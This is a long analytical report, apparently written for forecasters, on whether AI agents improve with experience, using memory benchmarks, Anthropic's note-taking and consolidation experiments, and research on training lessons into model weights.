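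A later experiment supports part of this. Huang and Ma built a memory called RIKA that separates what the environment has directly confirmed from what the agent has inferred. Confirmed facts enter the agent's context at once, but a generalisation enters only when the evidence for it outnumbers the evidence against by three. When the researchers removed this threshold and admitted every claim immediately, the database score fell from 0.281 to 0.225, losing a quarter of the gain. Admitting conclusions too early therefore does measurable harm, at least for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the only model on which they ran this comparison.

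### What has happened since June

In late November 2026, Asawa and colleagues' leaderboard still listed only the twelve June systems. It had no scores for GPT-6, Gemini 4, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2, although Snorkel AI's page already listed Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on other benchmarks. Cost alone does little to explain the missing scores, since a full run of the most expensive June system cost less than $65.

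The leaderboard's figures also differ somewhat from those in the June paper. On the leaderboard, Claude Code and plain context with Sonnet 4.6 both gain 24.1%, and Mem0 gains 22.4%. Plain context's lead in the paper is therefore so small that a change in how the organisers calculated the averages removed it, and a new set of runs could shift the results even more.

Huang and Ma made new runs in October on four models. Plain context gained 18.3% with GPT-5.4, 17.6% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 16.0% with Gemini 3 Flash and 14.7% with MiniMax-M3. The two models also tested in June scored close to their earlier results. With GPT-5.4, Mem0's gain fell to 14.0%, so it no longer matched plain context, and ACE again did badly, at 6.7%. RIKA gained between 20.1% and 23.9% and beat plain context on every model, by four to nine points. Huang and Ma designed RIKA and chose its settings, so another team's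 results might be less favourable. Still, their results are evidence that a memory system can do better than plain context.

None of this shows how well the strongest models of late 2026 improve across a sequence of tasks. But newer models have scores on ARC-AGI-3, a narrower test of learning in unfamiliar games. Another narrow test measures whether a model can use new knowledge it is given.

### The other CL-bench

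The second test, CL-bench, from the Chinese technology company Tencent and Fudan University, is easily confused with Continual Learning Bench, which is abbreviated CL-Bench. In the Tencent benchmark's name, the letters stand for *context learning*. A third benchmark, CL-bench Life, shares a leaderboard with the Tencent one. It has 405 tasks based on material such as everyday messages and fragmented notes, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A forecaster who finds a "CL-Bench score" should check which benchmark it comes from before comparing it with other results.

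The Tencent benchmark, as Epoch AI describes it, gives a model knowledge that it could not have seen in training, such as a fictional legal system, an invented game or a new financial instrument, and tests whether the model can reason with it. There are 1,899 tasks, and a model solves one only if its answer meets every item on an expert's checklist. According to the benchmark's summary, reproduced by HyperAI, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. GPT-5.1 is many releases old, so these figures are a starting point and poor evidence about present models.

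They do show that lack of room in the context window was not the main obstacle. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that the supplied material averages 10,400 tokens, about one per cent of a million-token window, and never exceeds 65,000. Even with the relevant knowledge in the window and not very far away, the model did not always apply all of it correctly. The same study tested twelve methods of helping models with the material, but they added little to supplying the whole text, much as the notepad and ACE added little in June.

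The ability to learn from written explanations matters for on-the-job improvement, because an agent that cannot use an explanation of a new rule will hardly benefit from its own notes about one. CL-bench tests only this ability, since experts have already selected and written down what the model needs. An agent at work has to discover that information itself, often from its own mistakes. CL-bench also does not compare a model's performance with and without earlier tasks, so even a perfect score would not show that the model improves with practice.

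### Learning an unfamiliar game

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) comes closer to learning by doing. It places an agent in a small turn-based game on a coloured grid, with no instructions or stated goal, so the agent has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. The easy first level works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player should have learned in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them could finish on first sight.

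The score depends on how many actions an agent needs, so it penalises trying everything:

level score = (human actions / agent actions)²

The human figure for a level is the median number of actions used by the people who completed it, and the designers cap the credit for beating it. An agent scores 25% if it needs twice as many actions as the human figure, and 1% if it needs ten times as many. Later levels count for more, so in a game of five levels, the last has five times the weight of the first.

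When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. By November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%.

Part of this rise comes from a change in what the models could keep between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model in two setups. In the standard setup, which is the same for every provider, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and its best score was 62.7%. In the other, the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, compacting it when it grows long, and the best score was 99.9%.

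The often repeated comparison between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, is therefore misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the two scores come from different setups and acknowledges that TNW had made the comparison itself. In the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September, which is still a very large increase. The standard setup had also held back the older model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, with retained reasoning and compaction, overtook Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%.

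For on-the-job improvement, the difference between the setups may be the most useful finding. With the same weights, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none" when the software kept its earlier work, and 62.7% at maximum effort when it had only its chosen notes. A model can look like a poor learner because the software around it discards its earlier work, and a developer can fix that without training a new model.

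When GPT-6 Astra kept its reasoning and ran at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. Models with room to keep what they learned no longer needed more experience than a person to master a small, unfamiliar system. In its notes, GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for each game's rules and the moves it planned, which suggests that it was building a model of the game and not just recalling which moves had worked.

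These games differ from a job in several ways. Most take a person only a few minutes, and their rules are deterministic and never change, so an agent does not have to discover that something it learned earlier is now false. The designers also make each game unlike the others, so little of what an agent learns in one helps it in the next. The score also combines learning with the ability to solve a hard level without experience of the earlier ones, because nobody runs the later levels with the earlier ones wiped from memory.

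Training on similar games could also raise scores without making models better learners in general. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it. It cites a Gemini model that used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning without having been given it. The foundation tries to prevent this from happening again by keeping the scored games private and making them different from the public ones, but developers can still generate many games in the same style.

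Even with these reservations, the rise on ARC-AGI-3 makes the June results doubtful evidence about current models. GPT-5.4, which gained 20.1% on Continual Learning Bench in plain context, belongs to the generation that could barely play these games. Its successors may also be much better at learning a database or an opponent's habits, or their progress may be confined to short puzzles with fixed rules. Running them through the six June tasks, with and without their experience, would help show which is true.

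## Learning held in saved notes and records

Anthropic has since made this comparison on one of the six tasks, the database questions, with models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5. Its agents began each question in a fresh session and carried over only their saved notes, so the results concern external memory rather than plain context. Anthropic published them on 6 November 2026 in *The components of agent memory*, which also covers a video game, a company archive and some legal work.

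### How a saved lesson can get lost

Suppose the bookkeeping agent finds in its third account that the ledger and the invoice from a supplier called Hartley differ by $40. It looks for a mistake and eventually discovers that Hartley bills freight on a separate invoice. For this to help with Hartley's next account, the agent has to decide the discovery is worth saving, write it down, find the note in a later session and apply it. It also has to correct the note if it stops being true.

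The agent makes the first decision before it sees which accounts come next. Once the account balances, the agent may conclude that there is nothing left to record. Or it may save every detail of every account, leaving the one useful fact about Hartley among hundreds of useless ones.

An agent can choose the right thing to save and still write a bad note. "Resolved $40 difference" doesn't help a later session. "Suppliers bill freight separately" is worse, because the agent will then look for freight invoices that most suppliers never issue. After a single account, the agent also can't know whether Hartley always bills freight separately, so a careful agent would record how many times it had seen the pattern.

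If the agent files the note under "March discrepancies", it may miss it when it searches for "Hartley" in an April session. It will also miss the note in any session where it doesn't open its notes. Even if the agent finds the note, it may still ignore it, for example because it has instructions to report every mismatch to the finance director. And if Hartley starts including freight in its main invoice in August, the agent will keep expecting a second invoice, a mistake that an agent with no memory would not make.

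If deciding what to save, writing it down, finding it later and applying it each succeed 90% of the time, the losses multiply and a lesson improves later work only 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). An agent that keeps its whole record in the context window skips the first three steps, because the software saves everything and includes all of it in the model's input. This gives plain context a large advantage as long as the record fits.

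### The database questions

In Anthropic's version of the database task, the agent answers a question, learns the correct answer and may then write a note. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好* (2026, in Chinese) gives the fullest account of what the models wrote. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested explanations for its mistakes. Opus 4.7 merged its notes into one reference document and began marking which facts it had checked. Sonnet 5 labelled answers as confirmed after the grader had marked them, and wrote corrections to the wrong ones.

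Opus 5 was the first model to complete the whole loop of recording a failure, guessing at the cause, testing the guess and saving the result as a rule for later questions. Most of its entries gave the rule and the evidence for it, and it added warnings about problems it had run into. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 worked the same way.

*에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (박, 2026), a Korean summary, gives the average scores of these three models. The last two columns are calculated from those averages, assuming a maximum score of 1.

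| Model | Score without memory | Score with memory | Gain | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.564 | 0.82 to 0.83 | about 0.26 | about 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 | 53% |

If Opus 5.5 had answered every question correctly, its scores would correspond to using about 5.2 of the 15 allowed queries per question without notes and 2.4 with them. In June, the leading system's normalized gain on the same task was 25%. The comparison is rough because Anthropic used different software, but the difference is large.

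The two newest models, the 5.5 models, gained less than the third because they started higher. All three finished within about two points of one another. The 5.5 models may also have had little room left to improve, since few answers can score above 0.93.

According to 机器之心, Sonnet 4.6 read its notes less than half the time before answering, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times in ten without a reminder. When Anthropic told Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and test its hypotheses explicitly, its score almost doubled. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) reports a rise from 0.364 to 0.641 for an older model, presumably the same result. If so, Sonnet 4.6 needed both its notes and careful instructions to reach the level at which Sonnet 5.5 starts without notes.

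Stronger models needed less direction. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 improved clearly when Anthropic told them only that they had a memory folder. The researchers also tested specific rules one at a time, and both models lost most of their gains from memory under the rule "record only failures". According to 机器之心, Anthropic's interpretation is that letting strong models judge what matters works better than fixing a rule in advance.

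That may be right, but this rule is bad for any model. When an agent counts the verified purchases correctly with one query, that query is the most useful thing it has learned, and under the rule it can't save it. A strong model also fails less often, so it has less to write under this rule. The experiment does show how much a memory procedure can hold a model back. If an agent with a prescribed way of taking notes shows a low gain, a forecaster should check whether the same model was free to choose its own way in any other test.

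### Two games

Anthropic also gave its models a memory folder while they played *Pokémon Red*, a long role-playing game in which badges mark the player's progress. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge. Claude Fable 5 had nine files in two folders, plus an overview file, and had won four badges. Opus 5.5 also kept a small set of notes, revised them as it played, and finished the game.

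Sonnet 3.7 wrote a file for each battle, each object it picked up and each character it met. These files went out of date as the game changed, and the model spent more and more effort looking through them. 机器之心 reports that near the 10,000th step, while building its fourth "main" folder, the model spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine, and did nothing in the game.

Fable 5 saved the plans, tactics and rules it had worked out, which it would otherwise have lost at the end of the session. It left out the player's money and position because the screen shows them at every turn. Its overview file held the current goal, plans for the coming fights and its own rules for using the memory folder.

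Even these notes were not always sound. Fable 5 failed to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, with seven balls. It then changed the timing of its button presses, caught the Magikarp with the next ball, and saved a rule to change the timing after three failures. Catching a Pokémon depends partly on chance, so the eighth ball may well have worked anyway. The rule does little harm in the game, but the bookkeeping agent could form a similar belief about a supplier from one coincidence and act on it for months.

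The comparison is better evidence of how the two models take notes than of how much the notes helped. Fable 5 is far better than Sonnet 3.7 in nearly every respect and would probably have won more badges even without the folder. Measuring the effect of the notes would require each model to play without them as well.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that access to saved files improved the model's performance in the card game *Slay the Spire* "three times more" than it improved that of Claude Opus 4.8, and that Fable 5 reached the final act three times more often. The launch announcement doesn't give scores, baselines or the number of games played.

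Those omissions matter a good deal. If notes raised Opus 4.8 from 10 points to 12 and Fable 5 from 30 to 36, Fable 5 would have gained three times as many points, but both models would have improved by a fifth, so one could just as well say that memory helped them equally. If Opus 4.8 gained only half a point, three times that gain would still be small. With few games, either difference could be largely due to the cards each model drew. It is also unclear whether the figure for the final act compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 or with Fable 5 without its notes. If the comparison is with Opus 4.8, the figure mixes the benefit of notes with ordinary skill at the game.

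### Repairing notes between sessions

An agent writes most of its notes in the middle of a task, before it knows the outcome. Consolidation lets it review them later. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, Anthropic's version runs in the background. It reads the existing notes and, if the user chooses, up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new set of notes without duplicates or outdated entries. The old set stays intact, so an operator can go back to it if the new one is worse.

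Anthropic calls this dreaming, by analogy with the human brain, which replays recent experience during sleep and stores part of it for the long term. 박 points out that nothing in the experiments shows agents remembering as people do. A more direct source for the idea is *sleep-time compute*, a proposal by researchers at the company Letta and the University of California, Berkeley, that a model should use the idle time between requests to reorganise the material it already has.

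The clearest example of a repair comes from *Pokémon Red*. The player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system entered from the west and exited in the east. A ledge near the entrance drops the player back onto the earlier road and cannot be climbed. Claude used a nearby Pokémon Center as a landmark and at some point wrote, wrongly, that the centre was on the eastern side. So when it left the building, it concluded that it had already crossed the mountain, recorded Mt. Moon as finished and soon fell off the ledge. Its navigation tool did not show the drop, so it decided that it had walked too far west, and the false note remained uncorrected.

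When Anthropic ran consolidation on this folder, Claude compared the notes with its session transcripts, found the error and rewrote the entry. With the corrected notes, it went straight back to Mt. Moon, crossed it and reached the next city. With the uncorrected notes, it never reached that city. According to 机器之心, it retreated to the earlier road three times, announced that it would stop, and went back to the previous town when it received an automatic message to continue.

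This is one folder and one pair of outcomes, so it can't show how often consolidation finds or introduces mistakes. It does show why an agent should keep its transcripts. The notes agreed with one another, so a reader could tell they were wrong only by checking the original record of what Claude had seen.

### Building a map of the documents

Consolidation can also produce new material. Anthropic had Opus 5 agents build a wiki from the internal documents of Stainless, a software company it had bought in May. The archive holds about 350,000 files and 420 million tokens, more than 400 times what fits in a million-token context window. Over as many as 128 sessions, the agents explored files, wrote and corrected pages, merged duplicates and checked statements against the sources. Anthropic then asked 25 questions about the archive and counted how many grading criteria the answers met.

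| What the agent could use | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki alone, after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki alone, after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search of the original files alone | 53% |
| Search and wiki together, at best | 61% |

The wiki helped when the agent used it alongside search, but it was a poor replacement for search. With both, the agent also used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question. The test had only 25 questions, so the eight-point lead could shrink or grow with another set.

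The experiment is also a loose example of on-the-job improvement, because the agents read what Stainless employees had written and did not learn from answering earlier questions. They were much like a new employee who spends the first week reading the files, which is valuable preparation but not experience of the work.

Further tests used legal documents. On 24 questions about mergers, agents that consulted a wiki met 87% of the criteria, against 73% for agents that only searched. More than half of these questions required facts from several files. On another task, most answers were in a single file, and the wiki brought no clear benefit. On a third, the agents turned ten documents totaling 115 kilobytes into a 68-page wiki of 203 kilobytes, nearly twice the length of the originals.

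In a test on company acquisitions, several agents building a wiki wrote to one shared table of contract terms at the same time and overwrote one another's entries. A brief based on that wiki contained 41 of the 57 facts the graders were looking for. Anthropic had Claude study the failure, change the instructions and rebuild the wiki, with one agent responsible for each contract's page and the terms quoted word for word. According to Lorica, the new version captured all 57. Since Claude revised the instructions after seeing what it had missed on this task, the perfect score is weak evidence of how well they would work on other contracts. The original failure is still a practical warning, because people usually hope external memory will let many copies of an agent learn from one shared store.

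Consolidation also determines what goes in the short text at the top of the memory, which the software loads at the start of every session. The agent doesn't have to search for this information or know that it exists. But the text takes up room in every session, any mistake in it is loaded each time, and models follow long instruction files less faithfully than short ones. Claude Code therefore loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory file, which serves as an index to the rest of the memory.

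### Tests of other memory systems

Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025), from Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois, tested a wider range of designs a year earlier in *Evo-Memory*. They turned ten existing datasets into sequences of tasks. For each task, the agent searches its memory, adds what it finds to the problem, answers, learns whether it succeeded and saves the episode. They compared more than ten memory designs, including two of their own that Shu and colleagues later used in *AGENTCL*. ExpRAG stores each task with its outcome and shows the model the most similar past cases. ReMem lets the model switch between thinking, acting and tidying its memory during a task.

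The largest gains came in four simulated environments where an agent must take many steps, such as finding and moving objects in a house. The table gives the average share of tasks completed.

| Setup | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24% | 27% |
| History | 49% | 30% |
| ReAct (reasoning before each action) | 57% | 32% |
| Mem0 | 50% | 31% |
| ExpRAG | 63% | 46% |
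| ReMem | 78% | 50% |

Sonnet 3.7's success rate more than tripled with ReMem, which combines memory with reasoning. ReAct, which has the model reason between actions but stores no learned procedures, already reached 57%. The 21 points between ReAct and ReMem are therefore a fairer estimate of what memory added than the 54 points between the baseline and ReMem. Wei and colleagues did not run ReMem with its memory wiped before each task, which would have isolated the effect of memory.

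Memory helped much less on single questions, such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science. The best design raised the average by five points for Sonnet 3.7 and six for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and several designs scored below the baseline. ReMem's gains were larger on datasets whose tasks resembled one another, with correlations of 0.72 for Gemini and 0.56 for Claude. This matches the conclusion in *AGENTCL* that an agent can reuse little when its tasks have little in common.

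Memory also reduced the number of steps taken. In the household environment, ReMem cut the average from 22.6 to 11.5. A forecaster who looks only at accuracy would miss this improvement, which an employer would notice even if the success rate had stayed the same.

Wei and colleagues also tried storing failed attempts alongside successful ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ExpRAG's success rate in the household environment dropped from 59% to 25%. ReMem, which can discard records, fell only from 66% to 57%, and with Sonnet 3.7 it stayed at 92%. This experiment and Anthropic's rule against saving successes both suggest that a record of what worked is usually more useful to a later session than a record of what failed, unless the agent has found out why it failed.

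*Continual-ARC* (2026) tests whether agents improve when familiar puzzles come back. One agent framework, as Lorica describes it, had decided what to save and stored a rule for every recurring puzzle. But its software picked six memory entries before it received the next task, and gave the model only those. The six entries included the right rule in only 40 of the 154 cases (26%) where a puzzle returned and its rule was available.

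Choosing six entries at random from a store of 23 would do equally well. Any method that picks a fixed number of notes regardless of the task will also get worse as the store grows, because six entries cover a quarter of 24 rules but only a twentieth of 120. The agent would seem to stop learning even as its memory kept filling with correct rules. The fault lay in the software, as it did with the notes-only setup on ARC-AGI-3.

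Repeated puzzles test whether an agent can reuse a solution, not whether it has improved at that kind of work more broadly. Lorica notes that a stored procedure can make a recurring task cheaper without making the agent better at unfamiliar ones. One experiment instead changed the weights of a 9-billion-parameter model, which two users shared and a stronger model helped train. Its success rate on unseen puzzles rose from about 18% to 62%, though some of the gain came from learning to operate the agent framework.

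### Consolidating or searching the logs

Since transcripts are cheap to store, an agent could skip consolidation and search its raw logs as needed. Nobody has yet shown which approach works better for an agent's own experience.

In the Stainless test, searching the original files beat using the finished wiki by five points, which favors search, at least if the agent can have only one of the two. The results on the merger questions favor consolidation. The difference probably comes from the kind of question. Search can find a passage that contains the answer, but no single passage answers a question such as "which of these contracts lets the buyer withdraw?" That requires reading all the contracts and combining the facts, which consolidation does once, in advance.

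*Evo-Memory*, a paper from outside Anthropic, also offers mixed evidence. ExpRAG, which simply retrieves similar past episodes, beat several designs that distil experience into workflows or summaries. In simulated environments, ReMem, which reorganises its memory, beat ExpRAG by 15 points with Sonnet 3.7 and by four with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But ReMem also gave the model more chances to think, so reorganising the memory may explain only part of the gain. On single questions with Sonnet 3.7, ExpRAG scored one point higher than ReMem.

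The case for correcting saved records is stronger when facts change. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites an experiment in which an agent that only ever added to its memory scored 0.21 after the facts had changed, lower than the 0.31 scored by an agent with no memory. Consolidation could solve this problem, but so might a search that prefers recent entries, and the two scores do not show which works better. The paper also cites a survey of 435 papers on agents that run continuously, which found that researchers had paid more attention to storing and retrieving information than to correcting or discarding it.

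Summarising can make a guess look like a fact. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025), which presents its own memory system, argues that existing systems blur the line between evidence and inference. If the bookkeeping agent's log records that Hartley billed freight separately once, and the consolidated note states that Hartley bills freight separately, a later session can't tell how weak the evidence was unless it can check the log. Anthropic's repair at Mt. Moon also relied on the transcripts, so consolidation seems to work best when the raw logs are kept too.

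If consolidation uses C tokens in advance and saves s tokens on each later question, it takes C / s questions to recover the tokens used. The Stainless wiki saved about 20,000 tokens per question. If each of its 128 sessions had used a million tokens, which is an assumed figure, recovering them would take 6,400 questions. A busy company might ask that many in a few weeks, and better answers are valuable apart from the token savings. Searching the files could easily be the better choice for an archive that people rarely consult or one that changes every month.

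A fair test would give two copies of an agent the same sequence of tasks and the same total compute. One copy would use some of its compute for consolidation between tasks, while the other would use all of it during tasks to search its logs and think. Some facts would need to change partway through the sequence, as they do in the database task, because otherwise the copy that never revises anything would have an unfair advantage.

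### Whether memory helps stronger models more

Anthropic's results suggest that better models benefit more from their notes. Sonnet 4.6 often left its notes unread, Opus 5 turned them into tested rules, and Fable 5 gained more from them than Opus 4.8 did in *Slay the Spire*. But Wei and colleagues concluded in 2025 that smaller models benefit most.

Anthropic's experiments required more of the model than most of the *Evo-Memory* designs did. In those designs, fixed software decides what to store and which past cases to show, so even a weak model receives a relevant example and only has to follow it. Anthropic's agents started with an empty folder and had to decide what to save, look it up later and apply it themselves. A model that can't judge what to save, or forgets to look, gets little from the folder. Sonnet 4.6 got little from it until Anthropic told it what to do.

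However, a model that already does well without notes has less to gain from them, which is probably why Opus 5.5 gained less than Opus 5. On any one task, the benefit of self-managed notes may therefore rise as models learn to manage them, then fall as models need them less. The fall would come later on harder tasks. This pattern would fit all the results so far, but they are too few and too varied to confirm it, and 박 warns against merging even Anthropic's own experiments into a single ranking.

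For a forecaster, the rise matters more than the fall because a new model can bring a jump in on-the-job improvement without new memory technology, just by being better at choosing what to write down. Anthropic's database agents, for example, all had the same sort of folder.

### Why the June results looked worse

In June, notepads and the ACE playbook did worse than plain context, and Mem0 at best equalled it. In November, notes produced large gains. The two findings use different baselines, so they conflict less than they seem to. Asawa and colleagues compared notes with the full record in the context window, whereas the baseline for Anthropic's database scores is a model with no experience. Most of the June memory systems also beat having no experience. Notes could have improved a great deal since June and still be worse than plain context on a task short enough to fit in the window.

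Part of the improvement is probably real, and the change of models is the best explanation. The newest Claude models in the June test were Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and according to Anthropic, neither went from a failure to a rule it had tested. If Sonnet 4.6 neglected its notes in Anthropic's test, that may explain why it did worse with a notepad than with a record it could not avoid reading.

Anthropic's agents may also have benefited from being free to choose how much to write, if anything, whereas Mem0, ACE and the notepad each followed a set procedure in June. The experiment with recording only failures shows that an imposed procedure can remove most of the benefit. It does not show that June's procedures were equally harmful, and nobody has tested them with the November models.

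The last explanation is that the November results may be less impressive than they look. Anthropic sells both the models and the platform on which it tested them, and it chose which experiments to publish. The database task is also the June task best suited to note-taking, since the agent needs a list of facts about tables and columns, and every June system improved on it.

Academic researchers face a milder form of the same problem. ReMem, MemProbe and RIKA each did best in a comparison run by its own designers. Asawa and colleagues mostly tested other people's systems and reported the poorest results for memory. An independent team could narrow the disagreement by giving Opus 5.5 the six June tasks twice, once with plain context and once with a folder the model manages itself.

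## Learning written into the weights

An agent that learns from notes or a long context keeps the same underlying model, and everything it has learned must reach that model as text. Training the model on its own experience would remove this restriction. Research on such training has moved quickly since mid-2025, though almost entirely on small models in laboratories.

### What a weight update could add

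Some skills are hard to put into words. After a few hundred accounts, the bookkeeper may sense that an invoice is wrong before she can say why, and a note to "watch for odd invoices" would not pass that skill on. Given enough examples of good and bad judgments, training can store such a skill in the weights, even if nobody can describe what separates the good judgments from the bad.

A retrained model also doesn't have to retrieve or reread the lessons stored in its weights, so it needs no more text to handle the fiftieth account than it did for the first.

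### Why new training damages old abilities

For each text, the training software calculates which direction to change each weight to make that text more probable, then moves the weights slightly in that direction. Nothing in this procedure protects what the weights did before. Weights that help the model predict a freight invoice from Hartley may also help it with arithmetic or French, so a change that improves the prediction can make the model worse at those.

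A model's original training avoids most of this damage because it mixes all kinds of examples. If an update harms the model's French, a French text soon pushes the weights back. A model that trains only on this month's accounts gets no such correction, and its other abilities can decay badly, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples in with the new. But *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the amount to replay grows with the model's experience. Developers also train models in many stages, which makes it hard to replay examples from every stage. Another remedy is to freeze the original weights and train a small added set, called an adapter. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights, and a typical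 LoRA adapter for it has about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. LoRA reduces forgetting but doesn't prevent it, because the adapter still changes how the model responds to every input.

Another difficulty, besides forgetting, is that a user's correction is a single short example, and training on it repeatedly can teach the model that one sentence while degrading its other abilities. The example may also be misleading. A note can record that Hartley billed freight separately once, but training on that case makes the model more likely to expect it again.

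Training an agent on its own work also requires a way to tell which of that work was good. A benchmark scores every answer, but an accounts department may not discover a mistake until the audit. An agent that trains on undetected mistakes will become more likely to repeat them.

### A model that writes its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) addresses the shortage of examples by having the model write more. In the paper's system, SEAL, the model reads a passage and lists facts that follow from it. SEAL trains an adapter on the passage and the list, then asks the adapted model questions about the passage without showing it the text. It tries several lists for each passage, and the model learns to write better lists by training on the one that led to the best answers.

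The main experiment used a model with 7 billion parameters (weights) and passages from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without seeing the passage.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own list, before practice | 39.7 | 41.0 |
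| Passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's own list, after practice (SEAL) | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone had almost no effect. After two rounds of practice at writing lists, the model produced better training material for itself than the much larger GPT-4.1 had produced for it.

Even so, it got more than half the questions wrong. The researchers chose SQuAD because the model could easily understand such passages when they were in its context window, so giving it a saved copy of the passage would have worked much better. The practice also required questions with known answers for every passage, which few workplaces could supply. Each trial took 30 to 45 seconds. Two rounds of 50 passages, with five lists per passage, make 500 trials, which would take four to six hours if run one after another.

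When a model trained with SEAL learned passages one at a time and kept every update, its scores on the earlier passages gradually fell. SEAL was not designed to prevent this forgetting.

A second experiment tested whether a model with 1 billion parameters could choose its own training settings for visual puzzles. After practice, it succeeded in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5%), compared with 20% before. The attempts covered only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because the model could solve them with the right settings.

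### A model that teaches itself from demonstrations

A model often does a task well when its context window contains a worked example, and badly when the example is gone. *Self-distillation* uses the first condition to train the model for the second. In the version by Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, the same model acts as teacher and student. The teacher sees the task and an expert's demonstration, while the student sees only the task. The student writes an answer, and for each token the software compares the probabilities the student gave to the possible next tokens with those the teacher would have given. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, reducing this quantity:

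loss = KL( π(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c) )

Here x is the task, c is the demonstration, and π gives the model's probabilities. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they match. (In practice, the researchers got better results with the two sides exchanged.)

Ordinary finetuning trains the model to imitate an expert's text, which may be very different from what the model would write. In self-distillation, the model trains on its own answers, so its weights need to change less. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the model solved 42% of the problems alone and all of them when given a demonstration. The model with the demonstration, which serves as the teacher, also stayed closer to its original behaviour than a conventionally finetuned model did (a divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26).

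The researchers then trained one 7-billion-parameter model on three skills in turn: science questions, tool use and medical reasoning. With ordinary finetuning, each skill declined once training on the next began, but with self-distillation the model learned all three and kept them.

The researchers also used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles to teach the model about natural disasters that had happened after its original training. Self-distillation got 89% of the answers entirely right, compared with 80% for ordinary finetuning on questions and answers and 9% for training on the articles themselves. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid, self-distillation scored 98% and ordinary finetuning 80%. A model that always had the right article in its context window did slightly better than self-distillation, scoring 91% on the first set of questions and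 100% on the indirect ones.

The benefit of self-distillation grew with model size. A 3-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary finetuning, while a 7-billion model did four points better and a 14-billion model did seven points better. This is probably because larger models learn more from a demonstration in context, which makes them better teachers. If this continues, progress in learning from context will also make it easier to train lessons into the weights, but the published results stop at 14 billion parameters.

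Self-distillation took about four times as long as ordinary finetuning and did not fully prevent forgetting. The trained model also picked up odd habits, such as beginning an answer with "Based on the text" when there was no text. The main limitation for on-the-job improvement is that the model learned only from expert demonstrations. Shenfeld and colleagues leave noisy examples and users' conversations to future work.

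### Changing only a few of the weights

If forgetting happens because new training changes weights that old abilities depend on, the trainer could try to change only weights that few other abilities depend on. Lin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which a table of a million memory slots replaces part of one layer. The model uses only a tiny fraction of the slots for each token.

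Training only the slots that a new fact activates still causes forgetting, because some of them do general work such as handling grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore score each slot with a formula that search engines use to find distinctive words:

score = (slot's share of all lookups in the new material) × log[(N + 1) / (n + 1)]

N is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference sample, here 1,000, and n is the number of those batches that use the slot. The logarithm is about 4.6 if only nine batches use the slot, and zero if all 1,000 do, in which case the slot is never chosen. The software then trains the 500 highest-scoring slots, or 0.05% of the table, and keeps everything else fixed.

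The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, filling each batch with paraphrases of a single fact, and then tested it on unrelated questions. Its score on these questions fell by 89% after ordinary finetuning of all the weights and by 71% with LoRA, but by only 11% with the sparse method, which learned the new facts at least as well. The sparse method used a different optimizer, the procedure that sets the size of each correction, which accounts for part of its advantage. It still forgot less when all three methods used the same optimizer.

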